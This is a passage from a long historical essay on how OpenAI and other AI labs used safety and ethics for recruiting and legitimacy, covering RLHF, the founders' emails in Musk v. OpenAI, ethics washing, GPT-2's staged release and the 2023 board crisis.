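The counterargument is that this research turned out to be very useful commercially. In 2019 Ziegler and his colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a language model, a program that writes text by predicting the next word. People compared passages of text instead of film clips. In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, released that November.

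Ziegler is therefore a good example for both sides. He is the sort of person 80,000 Hours hoped to help, and he did the safety research he joined OpenAI to do. His research also helped turn a text predictor that often failed to follow users' requests into something millions of people wanted to use.

The rejoinder shows that a lab can't easily keep its safety research apart from the rest of its business. The engineer in the story might refuse to work on capabilities, spend three years on alignment and still find that she had helped to start a commercial race. But the rejoinder doesn't show that the alignment work was capabilities research in disguise. Customers will pay for a system that does what they intend, so the commercial success is some evidence that the method worked.

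Christiano responded to this criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was simple and that people would have developed it anyway as language models improved. He also thought that alignment researchers needed it as a starting point for harder problems. It is plausible that others would have developed it, since any company with a capable but unhelpful model would have had a strong reason to look for something similar. But this defence is awkward for someone who also wants credit for the research, because the safety benefits would then have come soon without it.

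### What the founders wrote to each other

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". The case made public an unusual amount of the founders' private correspondence. OpenAI published some of it in March 2024 to defend itself and more that December, while court filings released many other messages starting that November. Each side chose documents that helped its case.

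The founders thought about recruitment from the beginning. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that even if he had no time for the project, his public support would probably be "really helpful for recruiting". That November, Brockman wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. He thought this was also the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution.

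Musk thought the announcement should also appeal to the general public. But three days before the launch he told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent", and he wasn't sure that Brockman understood this. His draft in the same email included the sentence about the goal and structure mattering most to the best in the field, so that sentence served to recruit people as well as to state a belief.

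On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all of OpenAI's new staff. About an hour later he reported that the staff felt great and were saying that DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side". This is the closest the correspondence comes to evidence that moral standing kept people at OpenAI, but it is second-hand, and Altman had just asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

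### Openness as a recruiting strategy

On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email warning that publishing AI research would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. It linked to Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* The court's copy redacts the sender's name, but according to Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), the sender was the head of DeepMind. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders.

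Ilya Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument about a hard takeoff fairly and agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should share the benefits, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

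OpenAI quoted this email in the main text of its March 2024 post to show that Musk had agreed to less openness. It left out the words about recruitment that came next, which it didn't need for that purpose. In those words, the chief scientist gave help with hiring as the reason for a policy that the public took for generosity. This confirms what Bostrom had suspected about labs in general.

The remark is about openness, however, so it would be wrong to quote it as an admission that OpenAI talked about safety to attract staff. The founders also did not keep the limits of their openness entirely secret. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired, the technology magazine, explaining that OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology, but he did not mention the recruiting motive.

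### The moral high ground

Brockman did mention safety in an email of 31 January 2018, which set out a plan to grow OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He was replying to Musk, who had just told his co-founders that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without drastic action. OpenAI (2024) published most of the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, with some names and a passage blacked out. Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, they should try their best to remain a non-profit and should put more effort into safety, "rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions".

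Brockman attributed the fig-leaf remark to Musk and didn't name the institutions. Still, by early 2018 OpenAI's leaders were privately complaining that rival labs could use a little safety work as cover, a complaint critics would later make about OpenAI. The leaders said they wanted to do better.

Musk had already spoken of the high ground in a September 2017 call, when he discussed turning the non-profit into some kind of company with a philanthropic purpose. According to notes from the call in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he said they had to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground", and called this "absolutely vital". He treated the high ground as something to preserve through careful presentation while the organization's structure changed. Brockman's email four months later is more creditable, since he thought they would have to earn the high ground by their conduct.

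The founders also paid attention to how OpenAI's ties to other organizations looked. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on condition that the two companies promote each other. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition. He then wrote that not looking like Microsoft's marketing tool would be worth "way more than $50M". In his January 2018 email, Brockman recommended the head of the Partnership on AI, an industry body, as a new director, partly because she would bring "a lot of outside credibility", according to the fuller copy in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

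This supports the claim that a board seat can lend a lab legitimacy, but it doesn't show that Karnofsky's seat did so. Musk doesn't seem to have considered Open Philanthropy's approval a great prize. He complained that same day that OpenAI's board, which then included Karnofsky, was very weak and needed "highly credible people". In Brockman's notes from the previous November, Musk grumbles that "dustin donated but doesn't even show up personally", presumably meaning Dustin Moskovitz.

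Altman may have valued it more. In June 2015 he had proposed Moskovitz as one of five people to govern the new lab, along with Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and himself. In September 2017, according to Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, Altman said Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million. The account is third-hand and Karnofsky had made no firm promise, but it suggests that the AI-risk community's support depended partly on OpenAI's charitable form, and that Altman knew this.

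### Were they sincere?

These emails show that the founders regarded moral standing as useful for hiring and other things. Their concern could still have been sincere, just as people who run a hospital may want to cure patients while knowing that its good works attract doctors.

Some of the messages suggest that the concern for safety was sincere. Altman told Musk in June 2015 that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he planned bylaws barring OpenAI from releasing any technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent, and he planned to mention this in employment contracts. On the call in September 2017, Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission be to minimise existential risk by building friendly AGI. This was MIRI's language, and he used it in private. But Musk was the main donor and was known to fear AI, so even private words to him may have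 been partly a sales pitch. Brockman assured him in January 2018 that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years.

The safety staff also seem to have had some influence. In January 2018 the founders were considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, to raise the billions they wanted. Altman warned the others that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it and said he wanted to give the whole team a say. Within weeks the founders dropped the idea. By then Musk had also turned against it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, so the safety team may not have decided the matter. Even so, it was reasonable to join OpenAI hoping that its leaders would listen.

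The lawsuit did not settle the question of sincerity. After a trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and that an antitrust part of the case remained open.

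Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* mentions trial testimony from Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, who described Altman as telling different people opposite things. Her testimony is a reason to be careful with his assurances, but it doesn't show that he misled any recruit about safety.

### What recruits gave up

If idealism drew people to OpenAI, they should have been willing to accept lower pay. Three days before the launch, the draft announcement still included a warning that OpenAI's pay would be low compared with other offers. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that the founding team received $275,000 a year plus stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran. The salary included a $100,000 raise given the day after the launch, and in return OpenAI had asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

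| Researcher | Rival employer | Offer or pay, per year |
|---|---|---|
| "John", probably John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000 in total, perhaps negotiable to $300,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| "Wojciech", probably Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook's AI lab | about $1.25 million, a verbal offer only |

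Zaremba seems to have given up a great deal of money, so he probably had some motive other than pay. Schulman probably gave up nothing, since OpenAI's salary alone was about what he could have got from DeepMind. His case weakens the idea that people accepted low pay to join the more virtuous of the two AGI labs. Brockman wrote that Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about taking such a large pay cut.

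The stock also made the sacrifices smaller than they appear from salaries alone. Brockman valued 0.12 per cent of Y Combinator's stock at $125,000, and the founding team's share was 0.25 per cent, or roughly $260,000 at the same valuation. If they received that much every year, their package would have been worth about $535,000, some 30 per cent less than Google was paying Goodfellow. That is a real sacrifice, but many people accept a similar one for more interesting work or better colleagues.

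Goodfellow took the job at OpenAI, having said that money was not his main concern, although he wanted to be able to buy a house. About a year later he returned to Google, apparently because of his colleagues there. His case is a reason not to read too much into anyone's choice of lab, in either direction.

OpenAI seems to have found that its moral appeal had limits. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that it was losing people "pretty much only" over pay. When OpenAI created its for-profit company in March 2019, one reason it gave was that it could now "attract employees with startup-like equity". From then on, recruits who believed in the mission could also hope to get rich, so it was even harder to tell whether the mission or the money had persuaded them to join.

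## 2017 to 2019: the claim that ties to safety and ethics blunted outside criticism

A lab also needs the tolerance of people it will never recruit, such as journalists, regulators and legislators. By 2018, scholars and journalists outside the AI-risk community were accusing technology companies of using ethics boards, published principles and university grants to win that tolerance. They called this ethics washing. Within the AI-risk community, some people suspected that their friends were keeping quiet about OpenAI.

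These complaints concern different harms, and one could be true of a company without the other. The scholars were thinking about facial recognition, bail decisions and patient records, and believed companies wanted to escape binding laws. The people inside were thinking about catastrophe, and feared that a small circle had stopped arguing honestly about it.

### Ethics in place of law

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited the term "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner argued that politicians agree something must be done about new technology but don't know what, and that ethics appeals to them because it looks like a policy but binds nobody. Companies can then regulate themselves under a more attractive name.

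Wagner's main example was the European Commission, which planned to base AI guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission didn't simply enforce the Charter. Under its plan, rights that citizens could claim in law would become advice to companies. The Commission threatened stricter rules if the advice failed, but did not specify what would trigger them. Companies would probably have to violate these "potential fundamental rights" often and publicly before the Commission acted.

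Wagner did not think all ethics was a dodge. He wanted any serious framework to meet six minimum conditions:

- it involves the people concerned early and regularly;
- it allows independent oversight from outside;
- it explains how and why it reaches its decisions;
- it keeps to a stable list of values and justifies the choice;
- it does not replace fundamental or human rights;
- it states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

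The secret ethics board that Google promised DeepMind in 2014 plainly failed the test of openness.

Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018), in *AI Now Report 2018*, explained more exactly how a code of ethics might soften criticism. A company that publishes one acknowledges that there are problems but gives nobody else the power to act on them, so the public has to take the company's word that it is addressing them.

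Whittaker and colleagues drew their evidence mostly from Google. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company was building AI for the Pentagon's drone surveillance. Google agreed not to renew the contract and published seven principles, but named no board to enforce them. It also promised not to build technology that violated widely accepted principles of human rights. Journalists then revealed that it was developing a censored search engine for China. Whittaker and colleagues also cited an experiment in which researchers told software engineers to consider their profession's code of ethics and found no effect on the engineers' decisions.

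This is good evidence that principles often fail to change conduct, but it does little to show that they keep critics quiet. In the Chinese case, the principles came closer to helping critics, because campaigners could accuse Google of breaking its own rules. Whittaker and colleagues accepted that ethical codes can be used this way, and that they can also teach people about risks and give them a common language.

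Their own position also complicates the charge. Whittaker worked at Google and Crawford at Microsoft, and both companies had helped to fund their institute, as had DeepMind. They still called for governments to regulate AI and for communities to have the right to reject facial recognition, and there is no obvious sign that company money had softened their criticism.

### The European guidelines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, served on the Commission's expert group while its guidelines were being developed. He came to believe that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay laws that would interfere with their business. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported his warning that companies were also paying for academic research to give the impression that something was being done.

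Metzinger (2019) pointed out in slides for a European Parliament event that only four of the group's 52 members were philosophers. Twenty-three came from companies, and industry made up half the group when lobbying associations were included, according to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*.

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, were asked to propose "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they listed research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and the final text had none, only "concerns" and "tensions" to weigh against each other. Ursula Pachl, who represented consumer organisations in the group, gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account. She said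 the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby for the largest technology companies, was among those who had worked for the deletion. Digitaleurope's head declined to comment.

The article also contains stronger evidence for the charge of delay than the fight over wording. The group was supposed to advise on legislation too, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 because it feared the ethics guidelines would be late, so work on ethics took time set aside for work on law, whether or not anyone planned it.

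Metzinger had lost the argument over red lines, so he was not neutral, but he was fair about the result. In extracts from his op-ed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. In 2024 the EU passed a binding AI Act, which bans some forms of social scoring, so the ethical debate didn't prevent regulation, though it may have helped to postpone it.

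AI risk played a part in this dispute. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term dangers, including systems so intelligent that they escape human control. Metzinger thought these dangers unlikely but worth considering. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and it shrank to a footnote stating that many members thought such dangers unrealistic. Haggstrom (2019) then publicly supported Metzinger's charge of whitewashing in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Haggstrom is a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, and he had helped Metzinger with text that the group didn't use.

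In the best-documented European case, concern about catastrophe did not protect the companies from criticism. Respectable ethicists found that concern embarrassing, and the people who held it were among those complaining about ethics washing.

### The Partnership on AI

Microsoft, Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, with DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman as a founding co-chair. Universities and charities also joined. The partnership's best-known critic was Rodrigo Ochigame, who wrote *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) for The Intercept. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate student in the AI ethics group led by MIT Media Lab director Joichi Ito, and left when Ito admitted taking money from Jeffrey Epstein.

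Ochigame divided the possible rules for a technology into no law, mild laws requiring adjustments that don't much affect profits, and laws that restrict or ban its use. Companies could accept either of the first two. He argued that research on "ethical AI" favoured those outcomes because it treated a disputed product as something to repair. If a facial-recognition system makes more mistakes with dark faces, for example, engineers can correct the bias and the police can keep using it. The correction doesn't address objections to police surveillance itself. Companies and wealthy investors paid for much of this research, and the companies cited it when they announced their principles.

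Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns a Californian bill that would have abolished cash bail and expanded the use of algorithms that estimate how risky it is to release someone before trial. He and his colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use these algorithms at all. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill, and the draft concentrated on better data, testing and training. One colleague wrote in an internal email that the presence of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) served "a legitimating function", although no non-profit had any power in the Partnership. Ito told an investor that the Partnership watered down what his group tried to say.

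Ochigame says that Ito and Suleyman agreed at a meeting in January 2019 that the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though they said they had started with better intentions. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

These emails are unusually good evidence because members of an organisation said at the time that it was using their reputations. They don't show that the tactic worked. Ochigame doesn't report that any official in California trusted the statement more because of MIT or the ACLU. He also acknowledges that none of the Partnership's big companies sold bail algorithms. He says this is why the Partnership's staff could make a concession in the final version, which noted that many experts opposed detaining anyone based on a score alone. But it also makes the companies' motive less clear, unless they wanted a precedent for facial recognition,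 where they had a large market to protect.

The AI-risk community was represented in the Partnership, since OpenAI joined it and Dario Amodei was an early trustee. But the names Ochigame's colleague complained about were MIT and the ACLU. Californian officials considering bail had no reason to care what people worried about superintelligence thought. The Partnership's legitimacy here came from a general claim to ethics, supported by a university and a civil-liberties group.

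### Ethics bashing

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) agreed that companies were misusing the word "ethics", but thought their critics had begun to misuse it too. Many critics now engaged in what she called "ethics bashing", treating moral philosophy as a public-relations technique, a rival to political organising, or an academic pastime. She defended moral philosophy as a way of comparing policies, which includes asking whether companies should be allowed to regulate themselves.

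Her reply works well against people who dismiss anything called "ethics", since Ochigame's own case against bail algorithms is a moral argument. It is less useful against his claim about money, because good philosophy can still serve a company's purposes if the company decides which philosophers to pay. Ochigame made a similar point about Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of research on fair algorithms. He believed her intentions were honest, but reported her recollection that managers at Microsoft encouraged the work because it might keep a new advertising system free of regulatory problems.

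Green (2021) wrote that the real dispute was over what "ethics" involves and who gets to define it. Wagner did not oppose ethics either, and later wrote *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (2021) with Sylvie Delacroix.

Defenders of safety research at AGI labs could also use Bietti's argument. Someone who dismisses a safety team as being only for show hasn't yet considered whether its research is good. But even good research can make a lab seem more careful than it is.

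### DeepMind's ethics unit

In July 2017 Britain's data-protection regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by handing the details of 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, which was developing an app to detect acute kidney injury. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and of the rules on patient data, according to *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*.

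Three months later DeepMind announced a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society, with eight staff and plans to grow to about 25. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, wrote that technologists must take responsibility for the effects of their work. SiliconANGLE linked the unit to the health data controversy in its headline, *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017).

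The timing is suspicious but hard to interpret. DeepMind may have planned the unit before the ruling, but journalists had exposed the data deal in 2016, so an earlier start wouldn't remove the suspicion. A company that has just got into trouble might also found an ethics unit because it has learned something. One person quoted in the article on DeepMind's "next big move" thought the company's people were sincere and that we would be better off if more companies did the same. When the interviewer raised the Royal Free affair, Suleyman pointed to the independent panel DeepMind had set up for its health work.

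The unit had six unpaid outside fellows, including Nick Bostrom. In its December review of the year, DeepMind (2017) gave Bostrom as its first example of the "renowned experts" who would guide the unit. At least one news report, *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017), presented the launch as an attempt to calm fears that humans would lose control of AI.

The tie to AI risk therefore had some visible effect, but DeepMind's trouble was over medical records, on which Bostrom had no special authority. If his name reassured anyone, it was about a different danger from the one that had just led to a legal finding. Nothing suggests that DeepMind chose him to draw attention away from the medical records, and some journalists were not distracted. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) reminded readers that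 the new ethics unit was not the ethics board of 2014, whose members were still unknown.

DeepMind also had more conventional support. That week the Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of sciences, announced a series of public lectures with DeepMind on AI and its consequences. The Royal Society's name probably impressed British officials and the general public much more than Bostrom's did.

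Wagner gave an example of how the unit's staff could use ethics to deflect a complaint. On a conference panel in 2018, he wrote, a member of DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the sharing of patient data without a legal basis. She was partly right, since the regulator had ruled against the hospital trust, not DeepMind. But if Wagner reported her fairly, she answered a legal question by appealing to the company's good character. His evidence is one remark, and it doesn't show whether the audience believed her.

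DeepMind's ethics unit didn't silence its academic contacts. DeepMind had planned to work with Whittaker and Crawford's institute, but a little over a year later they published their attack on corporate ethics codes. Bostrom's involvement was unlikely to impress them, because Crawford had written in a 2016 newspaper essay that worrying about superintelligence distracted people from the harm AI was already doing.

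### OpenAI before Congress

In April 2018, OpenAI's strategy and communications director testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, described OpenAI as a non-profit that wanted powerful AI to benefit all of humanity. He openly told members that much of its research was about "pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities", and said it had also made a substantial investment in safety research. A year earlier, Christiano had written that OpenAI was not investing much in alignment. The safety budget may have grown, or the two men may have had different ideas of what was substantial, but members of Congress had no way to tell which.

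Clark asked the government to help researchers and companies develop ethical norms. He expected the norms to become templates for law, but also hoped they would make "reactive regulation" unnecessary. His model was research on bias, which had led companies to change their systems "without the need for hard laws". He then cited Whittaker and Crawford's institute as an example of similar progress. That December, Whittaker and Crawford made government regulation their first recommendation.

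Clark's advice fits Wagner's pattern fairly well, since norms would come before law and partly replace it. Some of his other proposals don't fit, because a lobbyist who wanted weak oversight would be unlikely to make them. He wanted Congress to have a government agency measure progress in AI, and to consider reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied technology for the government until 1995. He also told the members that, however well-meaning the witnesses were, the best way to get a correct view was to learn about the subject themselves.

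Clark did not mention Open Philanthropy or Holden Karnofsky's seat on the board, and he talked mainly about familiar dangers such as faked videos, hacking and cleaning robots turned into bombs. But some of his material came from the AI-risk community. As evidence that OpenAI thought about misuse, he cited a recent report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage of FHI, Shahar Avin of CSER in Cambridge, and others. He named Brundage and Avin only in a footnote, and in the text he referred to "a wide set of stakeholders".

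He also attached OpenAI's new Charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI. A member of Congress who had never heard of FHI could still think better of OpenAI for making this promise. The community's ideas probably helped OpenAI more with members of Congress than the community's endorsement did.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fairly convincing English. OpenAI released a small version and withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

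Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was publicity. OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before the announcement, and newspapers described an AI too dangerous to release, which was more attention than a research paper normally gets. Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, publicly accused OpenAI of hyping its results and spreading fear while making it harder for other scientists to check them. GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a known design, and in August 2019 two young researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, three months before OpenAI released the original.

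OpenAI had acknowledged from the start that others could reproduce the model, but argued that a delay would give people time to study the dangers and that labs needed practice in holding models back before they built more dangerous ones. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could support either the criticism that the fear had been exaggerated or OpenAI's case for gradual release.

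OpenAI's earlier statements count in its favour. Ten months before GPT-2, Clark had told Congress that developers should think twice before releasing anything that others could easily misuse. In the Charter he submitted, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Ilya Sutskever had privately favoured becoming less open as early as January 2016. OpenAI did not invent this policy to get headlines for GPT-2, though it may well have welcomed them.

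The dangers OpenAI named in public were ordinary misuse, which people could worry about without fearing superintelligence. Its argument that labs should practise caution before more dangerous systems arrived was closer to the AI-risk community's concerns, and at least one opponent accepted it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had tried to copy the full GPT-2 model and planned to publish the result. He decided not to after talking with people at OpenAI and MIRI, and explained in his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that habits of caution mattered more than this particular model.

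If OpenAI meant its cautious release to disarm criticism, it failed with the researchers it most wanted to impress, and much of the criticism was about the caution itself.

### The capped-profit company

A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created what it called a "capped-profit" company, which could take money from investors and was under the control of the original non-profit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

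Critics thought a 100-fold cap on investors' returns was hardly a cap, and that OpenAI wanted to keep the reputation of a charity while paying like a start-up. OpenAI replied that it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff and could not raise them as a charity. Greg Brockman argued that a company that built AGI would create far more value than any existing business, so even a 100-fold return could leave most of it for the non-profit. This argument works only if OpenAI builds AGI. If it became merely a profitable software company, investors might never reach the cap and the non-profit would get little.

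The dispute also bore on Clark's testimony to Congress eleven months earlier. OpenAI was a non-profit when he testified, but its founders had been discussing a for-profit company since 2017. The Charter hinted at the change by mentioning the need for "substantial resources" and promising to minimise conflicts of interest, but a legislator reading it would not have guessed how soon the change would come.

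OpenAI offered its board as the main safeguard. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the company, and only those without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Karnofsky, who represented the largest funder of work on AI risk, was on the list of directors published with the announcement. His place on the board is the strongest evidence that a tie to AI-risk work lent OpenAI legitimacy in 2019, because the public was supposed to trust the new structure on the basis of who supervised it.

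Even so, few newspaper readers would have recognised his name, and most who did belonged to the community. An earlier plan for a for-profit company had reportedly annoyed him. If he still had doubts in 2019, he kept them within the board, as directors usually do.

### Silence among friends

In August 2020, just after the period, the researcher Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong, "Will OpenAI's work unintentionally increase existential risks related to AI?" The discussion raised the question of why it was so hard to debate OpenAI's effects in public. Shimi's question was itself carefully worded, since "unintentionally" implied that the lab meant well.

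People in the community have attributed the silence to friendship, shared funders and the hope of influence. Friendship is the simplest explanation. Calling the lab harmful meant telling a friend, or even a housemate, that his work was making a catastrophe more likely. If friendship kept people quiet, we would expect them to be franker in private than in public, and Ben Hoffman reported in 2017 that they were.

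The effect of shared funding is harder to assess. There is no known case of Open Philanthropy punishing anyone for criticising OpenAI, but it also funded MIRI and FHI, and researchers there might have withheld criticism rather than risk their grants. Hoffman feared that newcomers would mistake such silence for agreement, since they couldn't know who had been free to speak.

The hope of influencing a lab is different, because it can be a good reason for silence. Someone who thinks he can change Sam Altman's mind privately has a reason not to attack him in a newspaper. But outsiders can't tell whether his silence reflects private persuasion or approval. And since there is always another decision to influence, the same reason can justify silence indefinitely.

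However, Alexander and Bostrom did voice criticism publicly, as did Hoffman and Constantin later, to whom Christiano replied publicly. This rules out the stronger versions of the charge, which claim that nobody dared to speak. But after the grant, the most direct criticism appeared on personal blogs and in comment threads, where a journalist or congressional aide was unlikely to find it.

There was also a serious argument for restraint, because safety research had only recently begun to gain respect among machine-learning researchers. If the safety community had publicly called the leading labs a menace, researchers there might have stopped listening and the labs' safety teams might have lost their standing. The reaction to GPT-2 supports this argument. Machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of spreading fear when it merely delayed a release, so they would probably have been harsher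 towards anyone who wanted the lab to stop.

The scholars who wrote about ethics washing took the opposite course and still had an audience. More than 1,000 people registered for Whittaker and Crawford's symposium in 2018, and by then Google's employees had forced the company to give up a military contract. But these critics could point to products already in use, and they had many allies among the companies' employees. They also took risks, and Whittaker left Google in 2019 after accusing it of retaliating against her for organising protests.

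The AI-risk community could criticize AGI labs without being openly hostile to them. Bostrom's paper on openness came out in 2017, and DeepMind made him a fellow of its ethics unit the same year. His case shows that an AGI lab could still listen to a critic, though DeepMind had little reason to object to an argument against its rival OpenAI.

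## 2020 to 2026: how the bargain was judged afterwards

Defenders of the 2017 grant expected Karnofsky's influence on OpenAI's board to outweigh any credit the lab gained from his presence. He had four years on the board to use that influence, a year longer than the grant lasted. OpenAI's 2020 tax return shows that the grant was not renewed at its old size that year. Open Philanthropy had set itself questions to answer about renewal, but its answers seem never to have been made public.

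Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, and Dario Amodei had left OpenAI and helped to start a rival lab, Anthropic. People had worried that his friendships with OpenAI's staff would make him a lenient director, but those relationships instead led to his departure.

Helen Toner joined the board that September. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and was now director of strategy at a research centre at Georgetown University. Karnofsky may have recommended her, but that is a guess. People who followed the matter believed that Open Philanthropy had no formal seat after he left. If so, it had paid $30 million for a few years of access, but had no lasting right to choose a director.

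OpenAI (2021) said in its announcement that Toner's appointment as a director "advances our dedication to the safe and responsible deployment of technology". It was presenting her arrival as progress on safety before she could have done anything in the job, which is how critics had feared a lab would use a director. She was an expert on AI policy, so the claim had some basis, but OpenAI was asking readers to trust the lab because of who supervised it.

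### How one observer came to worry less

Later in 2021, members of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed why so few people were alarmed about OpenAI. In that discussion, the person who had mistaken the 2017 grant for an April Fools' joke described how their opinion had changed since the launch.

In 2015 they had thought OpenAI was a bad idea. They remembered that the writer Gleb Tsipursky had drafted a long open letter against it, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky had asked him not to publish it further. They took this to mean that people were trying to rescue the situation behind the scenes and that public hostility wouldn't help. When they realised the grant was real, they silently congratulated Open Philanthropy on a bold move. They worried still less when they learned that Paul Christiano had gone to work at OpenAI, along with others they trusted or "who were trusted by people I trusted". They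 began to worry again when Christiano left.

In 2017 one of Hoffman's readers couldn't think of anybody the grant would reassure. The grant did reassure someone, although it didn't persuade them that OpenAI was safe. They worried less because they concluded that capable people were dealing with the problem. Much of their trust relied on other people's judgment, as Hoffman had feared.

This account is one person's memory, some of it six years old. OpenAI's conduct also affected that person, who was encouraged when the lab held back some of its models. The story about the open letter doesn't fit the theory that friends of the lab kept critics quiet, because Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's launch had done great damage by splitting the AI safety community. If he did ask for silence, it was probably a tactical choice.

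### November 2023

In October 2023 Toner and several colleagues published a paper that Altman thought was critical of OpenAI, and he tried to get her off the board. On 17 November she and three other directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, removed him as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Sutskever changed sides. Four days after the firing, Altman had his job back, and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board.

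Toner's conduct counts against the idea that worried people go quiet once they are inside a lab. She published criticism while she was an OpenAI director and then voted to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. But OpenAI had offered its board as the main safeguard when it created the capped-profit company in 2019, and the board lost the first time it seriously opposed Altman. It had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't make the decision last when staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them all. Many employees also owned equity whose value was at risk.

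The directors may not have known enough to supervise the company even before that. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Two months earlier, a law firm that reviewed the firing for the new board had concluded that product safety concerns did not cause it. The two accounts partly conflict, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review. If Toner is right about ChatGPT, though, a director chosen partly for her knowledge of AI risk had no chance to comment on a major product before its release.

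The crisis is weaker evidence about the 2017 grant, because Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier and the vote to fire Altman depended on Sutskever, who owed his seat to being a founder. Failure was not certain either. The day after the firing, one defender of the grant still called it a good bet. He worried that Altman would start a less careful lab, or would somehow return to OpenAI and remove the safety-minded directors. The second is roughly what happened three days later.

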